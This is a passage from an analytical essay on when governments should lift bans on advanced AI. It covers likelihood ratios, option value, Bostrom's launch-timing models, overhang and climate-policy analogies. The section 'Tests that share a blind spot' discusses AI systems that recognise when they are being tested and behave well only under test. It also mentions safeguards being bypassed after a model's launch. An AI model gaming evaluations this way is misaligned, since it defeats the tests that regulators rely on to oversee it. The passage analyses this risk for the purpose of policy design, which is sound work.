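The left side is the odds that the technology is unsafe. Let B be 1, L be 10 and T be 50. If a re-ban is certain to work, the government can accept odds of up to 1 to 10, or a probability of 9.1%. If a re-ban is certain to fail, it can accept only 1 to 510, or about 0.2%.

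A *likelihood ratio* measures how much evidence it would take to get there. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the technology is safe than if it is unsafe. Multiplying the earlier odds of safety by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose safe technologies pass a test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30%. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the ratios for independent passes multiply together. The table assumes the government starts from even odds. Its last column applies when the government can learn only by lifting the ban.

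| Chance that a re-ban works | Highest acceptable p if waiting reveals the truth | Likelihood ratio needed | Passes needed | Highest acceptable p if only lifting reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 10 | 3 | 84% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 60 | 4 | 46% |
| 0% | 0.2% | 510 | 6 | 9.1% |

With these numbers, the evidence for a step that nobody can reverse has to be 51 times as strong as for one that the government can certainly reverse. The gap could be that large between publishing a model's weights and offering the same model as a hosted service. Each percentage point of risk that the re-ban will fail adds 5 to the required likelihood ratio, so the government may gain more by improving its means of recall than by running another test.

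A government that looks only at average gains can lift a ban too soon, because it ignores option value. Suppose p is 5% and a re-ban cannot work. Lifting the ban now brings an average gain of 0.45 per period, or 22.95 over all 51 periods. Waiting one period and then lifting it regardless brings only 22.5. But a government that waits one period, learns whether the technology is safe, and lifts the ban only if it is can expect 47.5. The additional 25 over lifting the ban regardless is the option value as Arrow and Fisher defined it, and equals the later losses that the government expects to avoid by using what it learns. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the net advantage of waiting over acting at once, which investment theorists also call option value. Here the net advantage is 24.55, because waiting gives up the first period's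 average gain of 0.45.

The number of passes needed depends on how likely the government initially thinks it is that the technology is unsafe. Starting at 10%, it would need one, two or four passes in the table's three cases. Starting at 90%, it would need five, six or eight. There is no agreed starting probability for advanced AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. At low probabilities, overcoming a disagreement that large takes five passes.

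A demanding standard also rejects many safe technologies. A safe technology would pass six tests in a row only 53% of the time. The government could allow some failures, but each one is seven times as likely if the technology is unsafe. If a technology was initially as likely to be safe as unsafe and failed once, it would therefore need eight passes to meet the strictest standard.

Some of the assumptions behind these figures overstate how cautious the government should be. With a discount rate of 3% per period, the required ratio for an irreversible step would fall from 510 to about 267, which still takes six passes. The speed of learning matters more. If each period of waiting had only a 10% chance of revealing the truth, the highest acceptable p for an irreversible step would rise from 0.2% to 1.6%. Other assumptions understate the caution needed. A re-ban cannot repair a catastrophe that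 happens in the first period, so for such a danger the government should treat r as zero even if it could easily restore the law.

### If only lifting the ban reveals the truth

The last column of the table compares lifting the ban with keeping it forever and never learning. If the government keeps the ban, it gives up the benefit of all 51 periods instead of one, so the right side of the formula is 51 times as large and the acceptable probabilities rise to 84%, 46% and 9.1%.

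In this example, a government can justify lifting a ban on a technology it considers up to 84% likely to be dangerous. It risks a loss of 10 for one period in return for a 16% chance of a benefit lasting 51 periods, and a re-ban is certain to stop any further harm. If a re-ban cannot work, the limit drops to 9.1%, because the government will learn whether the technology is dangerous but be unable to act on it.

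Whether people can learn by waiting depends on what they need to know. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann, who give both examples, thought that many environmental disputes were like the forest case. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that the case for adopting AI sooner to learn about its harms is stronger when adoption is reversible. In the table, the limit likewise rises from 9.1% to 84% as a re-ban becomes more reliable.

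A government usually has options besides full repeal and a permanent ban. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the case for development depends on how much development it takes to learn anything. Suppose a trial at 1% of full scale would show whether the technology is safe, and any harm from the trial stayed at that scale. Compared with lifting the whole ban, the trial gives up 99% of one period's benefit and avoids 99% of the expected harm. The limits for full repeal therefore return to 9.1%, 1.6% and 0.2%, as if the government could learn by waiting. The trial would be worthwhile even if the technology was about 91% likely to be unsafe and nobody could take back what the trial released.

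If an unsafe technology escaped from the trial and spread at full scale, with no chance of a re-ban, the limit for the trial would fall from 91% to 9.1%. A small trial would then need as much evidence as full repeal does when the only alternative is a permanent ban.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend a similar sequence in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The regulator first decides whether to release an AI algorithm immediately or test it in a controlled "sandbox". After a test, it uses the results to decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm would not work as well, because developers have different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. The sequence works only if the algorithm can be withdrawn, so testers must not leave the sandbox with a working copy.

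### Bostrom's model of testing before launch

The worked example treats safety as fixed, but developers can also make a system safer as they test it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models both testing and safety improvements. The model begins when developers have a system that is capable enough to launch but has not yet been launched. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker considers all seven equally likely.

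Safety work then lowers the risk, very quickly at first and very slowly later. The developers run a test each time the risk falls by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker updates the seven probabilities after each result and can choose whether to launch or wait about every 18 days.

Bostrom works backwards from the end of the schedule to calculate the best rule for when to launch, given the test results so far. Under this rule, a system launches early if it keeps passing tests and has to wait if it keeps failing them. On average, the rule does better than the best launch date fixed in advance, sometimes because the launch comes sooner and sometimes because the risk at launch is lower. The gain is small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

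The first few tests show how much a pass lowers the estimated risk. The average of the seven starting risks is 50%, and safety work has reduced it to 40% by the first test. A pass then lowers the estimate to about 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. After three passes in a row, the estimate is about 8.5%, compared with 25.6% from safety work alone.

Tests of this kind become much less useful as the risk gets lower. Bostrom notes that they usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Systems with these risks pass 90% and 80% of the time, so each pass favours the safer one by a ratio of only 1.125. If the risks stayed fixed, reaching a ratio of 10 would take twenty passes. Reaching the 0.2% limit in the worked example would therefore depend mainly on making the system safer. Even if the decision-maker knew the risk had started at 1%, developers would have to reduce it by 20% eight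 times to get below the limit.

In Bostrom's model, a launch is final and waiting produces information, yet the best policy is typically to launch the system within a year or two unless it starts out very risky. The delay is short largely because the model includes the deaths of people waiting for the system's benefits. Bostrom also warns that testing is of little use if decision-makers are unwilling or unable to act on the results.

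### Tests that share a blind spot

Both the worked example and Bostrom's model assume that test results are independent for a given true level of danger. Under that assumption, an unsafe system that has passed five tests is no more likely to pass the sixth than other equally unsafe systems. Real AI tests probably violate this assumption. A system that can recognise when it is being tested may behave well in every test, and testers who share an idea of what danger looks like may all overlook the same thing.

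Suppose that 1% or 10% of unsafe systems pass every test. The other unsafe systems pass slightly less often than before, so unsafe systems as a group still pass any single test 30% of the time. An agency checking each test separately would notice no difference, but passing all the tests would be much weaker evidence that a system is safe.

| Tests passed in a row | Likelihood ratio if tests are independent | If 1% of unsafe systems always pass | If 10% of unsafe systems always pass |
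|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 81 | 38 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 49 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 729 | 50 | 5.3 |

If 10% of unsafe systems always pass, no number of passes can produce the likelihood ratio of 10 that even a fully recallable step needs. If 1% always pass, the ratio peaks at about 50, which is too low for a step with a 90% chance of recall. Further passes eventually weaken the evidence, because even safe systems fail occasionally, unlike systems that have learned to pass.

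The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of unsafe systems that always pass, however many tests the agency runs and however good safe systems are at passing them. For the ratio to reach 510, that share would have to be below 1 in 510. The agency could estimate the share by deliberately building dangerous models and checking whether the testers caught them. But to be 95% confident that the share was low enough, it would need the testers to catch more than 1,500 such models in a row. These models might also be easier to catch than those that become dangerous by accident.

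Running different kinds of tests would help more than repeating the same one. An agency might test a model's behaviour, examine its internal workings, and have outsiders try to make it misbehave. It should also require developers to report every test run. An unsafe system that passes 30% of the time has a 76% chance of passing at least once in four tries, so reporting only the best result provides little evidence of safety.

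### When the possible loss has no limit

The loss of 10 per period in the worked example is arbitrary, and a catastrophe could be far worse. If the loss L were 1,000 and a re-ban could not work, the government would need a likelihood ratio of 51,000. Passing ten independent tests would be enough, since each pass multiplies the ratio by three. But if even 1% of unsafe systems passed every test, the ratio could never exceed 100. If the loss had no upper limit, no probability of danger above zero would be acceptable, and no finite amount of evidence would justify lifting the ban.

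In an example from Koh and Sanguanmoo, a safe technology brings a benefit equal to its level, while a harmful one causes a loss that grows exponentially with its level. In the simplest version, somebody who is 95% sure that the technology is safe should stop at a level of about 2.9. At 99% the stopping level is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. Each tenfold reduction in doubt raises the stopping level by only about 2.3. A government that set one standard of proof at the start, say 99%, and used it for every later step would soon allow the technology to advance further than the evidence justified.

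One way to get a usable answer is to limit the size of the loss. Bostrom does this by counting only the interests of people alive now, but leaving out future generations is a large moral assumption, and including them could increase L enormously. A legislature could instead choose the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe directly, as in the AI Futures Project's proposed ceiling of 1% a month. It would then not have to put a value on human extinction, but it would still have to defend the number it chose. It would also have to consider whether keeping the ban could lead to an unlimited loss, in which case the formula no longer gives an answer.

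### Evidence gathered under a ban

The easiest evidence to collect during a ban, that nothing has gone wrong, is usually weak. In the example from Acemoglu and Lensman, where a dangerous technology would take twenty years on average to cause a disaster, twenty years without one have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, slightly less than one pass of the test in the worked example. A ratio of 510 would take about 125 such years. If the ban prevents the uses that would cause the disaster, years without one provide no evidence.

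Tests can have the same weakness. Under a ban, a few vetted people use the technology, and they have little reason to abuse it. Once the ban is lifted, millions may use it, some will look for ways around its safeguards, and companies will connect it to other systems. If 5% of unsafe technologies would seem harmless in every permitted test and become dangerous only in wide use, the likelihood ratio from such tests could not exceed 20. In the worked example, a ratio of 20 is enough for a fully recallable step, but far too low for a step with even a 10% chance that a re-ban would fail.

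Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, which showed how quickly outsiders can add to what testers know. If Anthropic had published the weights, the discovery would have come too late to help.

Evidence about published weights also has to cover what people might turn them into. Nobody could have tested the many thousands of Qwen derivatives before the original models came out. Testers can retrain a model, as O'Brien and colleagues did, to see how easily its dangerous abilities return, but they can only use the methods and data available at the time. Anyone who keeps a copy can try again years later with better ones.

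A hosted release to verified customers can provide some of the missing evidence while the government can still reverse its decision. It also lets officials test the recall, which matters because the required evidence depends heavily on r. They could order a shutdown without warning, measure how long it takes and check whether any copies are still running. Anthropic's quick shutdown of Fable 5 is encouraging evidence about recalling a hosted model from a cooperative company, but it is no reason to raise the estimate of r for a company that refuses or for weights that somebody has already copied.

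## When keeping the ban is also irreversible

Demanding more evidence before an irreversible step means keeping the ban for longer, and delay does permanent damage too. If a ban prevents someone from developing a cure in 2030, lifting it later won't help the patients who died in 2031. Engineers and safety researchers who are barred from working on a technology find other careers, which helps the ban hold but leaves fewer competent people to manage its end. A ban meant to last five years may also gain enough supporters to last fifty.

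The earlier worked example assumed that waiting would lose only one period of benefits. That is right only if the government can still lift the ban once it has good news.

### Bostrom's surgery argument

Bostrom argues against long delay by counting years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, whereas critics of AI companies often compare it to Russian roulette.

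His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. With it, they would die only as often as healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries do now, or about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody, it raises average life expectancy when

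(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

Replying to a critic on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" because of this model. It leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer, which his next models add. In the basic version, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the old rate. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time can be rearranged to give the level of risk at which to launch:

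(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and s is the rate at which the risk falls. The table shows this level and the best wait if the risk starts at 50%. In the fourth column, later years of life count for less. The last column is also based on the assumptions that life after the launch is twice as good and that people value each extra year less the more they have.

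| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait, basic model | With a 3% discount rate | With all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |

In the model, the best delay before launch is a few years if safety research goes quickly, whatever the other assumptions are. If it goes slowly, the best choice can be to launch at once or to wait for decades, depending on how people value distant years.

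The basic model also overstates the near-term harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, a rate chosen to give an average of 40 more years of life. About 62 million people actually die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.75% of the world's population. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but only slowly at first. At the actual rate, if the risk falls by 10% a year, it would be best to launch when the risk reaches about 6%, instead of 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, the best wait would be about a decade, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

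### Short pauses late in development

Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. He supposes that safety work then reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, such a system is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause after the system arrives is about four months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is between 50% and 99%.

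The two fast periods end at these points, so the finding largely restates the assumed schedule. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research would go at that stage. The assumption is plausible, though, and it implies that an early ban would use up years when safety research is least productive. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to speed up development at first and pause later.

A late pause has its own dangers, because somebody can steal the finished weights and the developer has to resist using or selling a very valuable product. A leading company could also pause alone only until a rival caught up. Bostrom estimates the current lead at a few months, which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in his model. A long enough pause would therefore usually need a government or an international agreement.

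### Whose interests count

Bostrom's models count only people alive now, and this choice greatly affects how long a delay can be justified. In a 2003 paper that also counted future generations, he concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, while delay would only make a good future start later.

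Many replies to the 2026 paper focus on this omission. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to do well and the world not to end, and a count of life-years leaves most of that out.

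Another commenter on Bostrom's post compared two bargains. In the first, a launch has a 97% chance of killing everybody, while in the second, it is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The simple model treats these as equal. Most people would find the second monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery differs morally from allowing technology to advance, and that many people dislike such unequal outcomes. Both points are fair, but neither accounts for the value of the future generations that the first bargain puts at risk.

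The commenter who compared the two bargains also reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Every launch date in Bostrom's original table became at least four years later. A modest concern for future generations therefore removes the case for hurrying, but not the case for launching eventually.

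It is unclear how concerned people are about this. One participant in the discussion cited falling birth rates and a survey whose respondents, when asked directly, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka replied that governments plan more than a lifetime ahead for nuclear waste and climate change.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, just as a patient must agree before surgery. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but a majority vote to wait would also decide for the old, the sick and the poor, who, according to the paper, have more to gain from an early launch.

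Bostrom writes that the paper analyzes one moral perspective, not his overall view, and that it does not by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expects people to repeat the surgery comparison as an argument for speed, then retreat to these qualifications when somebody objects. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom himself of preparing such a retreat, and thinks Bostrom should be held responsible for publishing this analysis before one that counts future generations. Kulveit's worry is reasonable, but neither complaint shows that the calculations are wrong.

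### How a pause can go wrong

Even supporters of a delay have to consider what a real government would do with one. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several would use up the political support a later ban would need. A pause might come too early, look pointless and make people unwilling to try again. If governments ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, the people who gave the warnings would lose credibility. The campaign might also radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to unite against it and push safety researchers aside.

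A ban could also fail by pushing development into secrecy or into less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work from companies to armies, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses. Countries could cheat on an international agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Badly written rules might create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. A ban would also leave the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, which better systems might have helped to reduce.

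The list contains no probabilities, and Bostrom does not compare it with the ways unrestricted development could go wrong. Some items describe a pause that fails to happen, which is a weak argument against one that works. Still, stronger enforcement cannot solve all these problems. A company that pauses alone has to resume development when a competitor catches up, so its pause cannot last forever. A strict worldwide ban would prevent much of the secret and foreign development, but it would also leave no country to show the others what benefits they were missing.

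### Temporary bans that last

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an open-ended AI ban that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He distinguished moratoria that governments soon lifted from those that became lasting bans. The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research ended within a few years, while restrictions on human cloning and heritable changes to human genes have mostly stayed.

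Barnett's main example of a temporary measure that lasted is Germany's moratorium on nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. It then decided to phase out nuclear power, and the last plants closed in 2023. The example is not clear-cut, because a 2002 law had already planned a phase-out, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only shortly before the accident. The moratorium revived an older policy that many voters had wanted all along.

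An AI ban could also last because nobody can meet the conditions for lifting it. Barnett doubted that developers could prove within decades that a system was safe if it might be hiding its intentions. High standards of evidence make the conditions harder to meet. In the worked example, an irreversible step needed a likelihood ratio of 510, but if even 1% of unsafe systems passed every test, no series of tests could produce a ratio above 100. A government that adopted this standard and relied on those tests would make its ban permanent, perhaps without realising it.

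Bostrom suggests another cause, similar to a swimmer's reluctance to enter cold water. People may sincerely intend to launch a system next year, then postpone it again when the date arrives, because the danger is close and the benefits are still distant. In Bostrom's basic model, the planner launches when the risk falls to a fixed level, so each year of progress brings the launch a year closer. A commenter thought that a planner in Bostrom's models who repeated the calculation each year might always find a three-year wait best, but the wait becomes endless only if safety research stalls or the people in charge keep changing their standard.

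A lasting ban is still easier to reverse than the publication of a model, because a legislature can repeal it at any time. The exception would be a ban enforced by a powerful AI system that nobody had the authority to switch off.

### What builds up while a ban holds

A ban on large training runs does not by itself stop people from making better chips or finding better methods. These improvements can accumulate unused, and AI researchers call the result an *overhang*. When the ban ends, developers can use all of them at once, so capability may jump instead of rising gradually. People would then miss the chance to learn from intermediate systems.

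Suppose a ban lasts ten years. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, according to Matthew Barnett. At that rate, the same money would buy about 16 times as much computation when the ban ended. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, a training run on the old budget would achieve what would have taken nearly a million times as much computation as that budget bought before the ban. This is close to an upper limit, because researchers need large training runs to find out which ideas work at scale, and the ban would prevent those runs.

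An overhang can also prolong the ban that created it. Barnett argues that officials who foresee a sudden jump will hesitate to lift the ban, and the jump grows while they hesitate. They could raise the limits slowly, but a rival who left the agreement would have no reason to do the same.

If these improvements continue, the ban may eventually fail without anyone lifting it. Barnett estimated that a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, cost about $1 million in 2023. If the cost kept halving every two and a half years, it would be about $1,000 in 2048. Barnett thinks 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, based on an uncertain estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Making chips eleven times as expensive would delay the fall to $1,000 by only about a decade.

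The people who want the ban accept part of this argument. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the companion website for the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods, or that somebody would evade the ban. They also think that keeping humanity at its present level forever would probably require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities, and they would oppose keeping it there even without such control.

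Yudkowsky and Soares's solution is to use the time during a ban to make people more intelligent. Scientists usually learn by trial and error, which the two think will not work for superintelligence because the first serious error could leave no chance to try again. They hope biotechnology could produce researchers who are far better at knowing when they are wrong and might get it right the first time.

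This plan would probably take decades. Even if doctors could start altering embryos to raise intelligence tomorrow, the children would need about twenty-five years to become researchers. Many countries also ban heritable changes to human genes, one of the bans that Barnett says have lasted. Under this plan, governments would have to lift that ban before ending the one on AI, and the genetic changes could be irreversible too.

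The plan therefore depends on slowing research and hardware as well as training, which the MIRI draft is meant to do. If the law cut research to a tenth, the less effective end of Scher's estimate, and progress slowed in proportion, methods would become only three times as efficient in ten years. The overhang would then be about 48-fold instead of nearly a millionfold if chips kept improving, and threefold if governments stopped that too. At that rate, the computation needed for a dangerous model would take 63 years to fall a thousandfold, instead of 6.3, which would give the children time to grow up.

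Barnett doubts that governments could enforce such limits for more than a few decades without a global police state. Governments have not eliminated tax havens, and the rewards for breaking an AI ban could be much larger. The damage might also outlast the ban, as the effects of communist rule on political attitudes in East Germany outlasted the Berlin Wall. Scher's proposals rely mostly on whistleblowers and inspections, and would be far less intrusive than the universal surveillance that Bostrom estimated would cost $140 per person. These measures might be enough while advanced AI still requires large clusters and skilled staff, but probably not once it runs on ordinary computers.

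### Permanent costs on both sides of climate policy

Climate economists have long studied a choice with permanent consequences either way. A government that cuts emissions too little may regret it, because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. A government that cuts too much may regret buying expensive equipment that has few other uses. If people expect to learn more about the damage, the lasting carbon dioxide is a reason to emit less now, while the specialized equipment is a reason to spend less now.

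Charles Kolstad (1996), in *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation*, included both permanent emissions and unrecoverable investment in a model of the climate and the economy, and found that the unrecoverable investment mattered more. The permanence of emissions affects today's decision only if people might later want to take carbon dioxide back out of the air. Otherwise, they can respond to bad news by emitting less from then on. In Kolstad's model they could usually do so, but they could not recover the money spent on equipment they turned out not to need.

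Robert Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2002) likewise found that uncertainty was a reason to postpone climate policy. Adopting a policy commits society to a large cost all at once, while waiting another month adds only one month's emissions.

This depends heavily on which damage and investments a model includes. Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade argued in *Nature* in 1997 that energy systems change slowly, so delay can make later emissions cuts much more expensive. In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger added the possibility of abrupt, irreversible climate changes, which justified stricter policy and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to half a degree.

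For a ban on AI, Kolstad's and Pindyck's reasoning favours waiting, which here means keeping the ban. A government that had published a dangerous model would want to take it back but could not. Lifting the ban could commit society to all the later harm at once, while keeping it another month gives up only a month's benefits. The argument weakens if the ban might become permanent in the meantime, because the extra month could then lead to the loss of decades of benefits.

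### Weighing one permanent loss against the other

The worked example can include this possibility. Let h be the chance that the ban becomes permanent while the government waits, so that people lose the benefit of all T later periods even if the technology is safe. The government should then lift the ban now only if

p/(1−p) < B(1+Th) / (L[1+T(1−r)])

As before, p is the chance that the technology is unsafe, and r is the chance that a re-ban works. The table uses the earlier values of B = 1, L = 10 and T = 50, and sets r = 0, meaning that a re-ban cannot work.

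| Chance that waiting makes the ban permanent | Highest acceptable p | Likelihood ratio needed from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 510 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 85 |
| 50% | 4.9% | 20 |
| 100% | 9.1% | 10 |

A 10% chance of a permanent ban cuts the required evidence to a sixth. If the ban is as likely to become permanent as a re-ban is to fail, the two dangers cancel out, and the decision depends only on how B compares with L. Critics of long bans are therefore right that hardening can matter as much as diffusion. But h is the added chance of a permanent ban from waiting one more period, which should usually be small. A 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year, which would still require a ratio of nearly 120.

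How long each loss lasts matters as much as how likely it is. The formula assumes that a hardened ban and a failed re-ban both last fifty periods. If a later legislature would probably repeal the ban after ten periods, a 50% chance of hardening would count no more than a 10% chance of a fifty-period ban. A failed re-ban could last longer, because people can keep copies of a published model indefinitely.

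The size of the losses depends partly on whose interests count. If only people alive today count, a cure for ageing is enormously valuable, which raises B. Counting future generations raises L by much more. The choice of whom to count can change the answer more than any of the probabilities in the table.

A government can also reduce what people lose during a ban by letting them have some of the technology's benefits. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that participants in a 2023 debate broadly agreed that a successful pause would forbid the most advanced models but allow smaller ones and new uses, perhaps under a regulator. The MIRI draft similarly lets people keep using existing AI. If permitted systems provided half the benefit, people would lose half as much by waiting, and lifting the rest of the ban would require twice as much evidence.

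Medicine matters most here, because deaths account for most of the harm from delay in Bostrom's models. In the scenario where a capable system is ten years away and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other advances cut death rates to those of healthy young adults by the time the system arrives, the best pause rises to 6.3 years. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would save many lives quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach patients. A commenter complained that he never estimates the chance of such advances, even though they would change his results considerably. A government could improve that chance by exempting medical AI from the ban, as long as the exempted systems could not also help someone build what the ban forbids.
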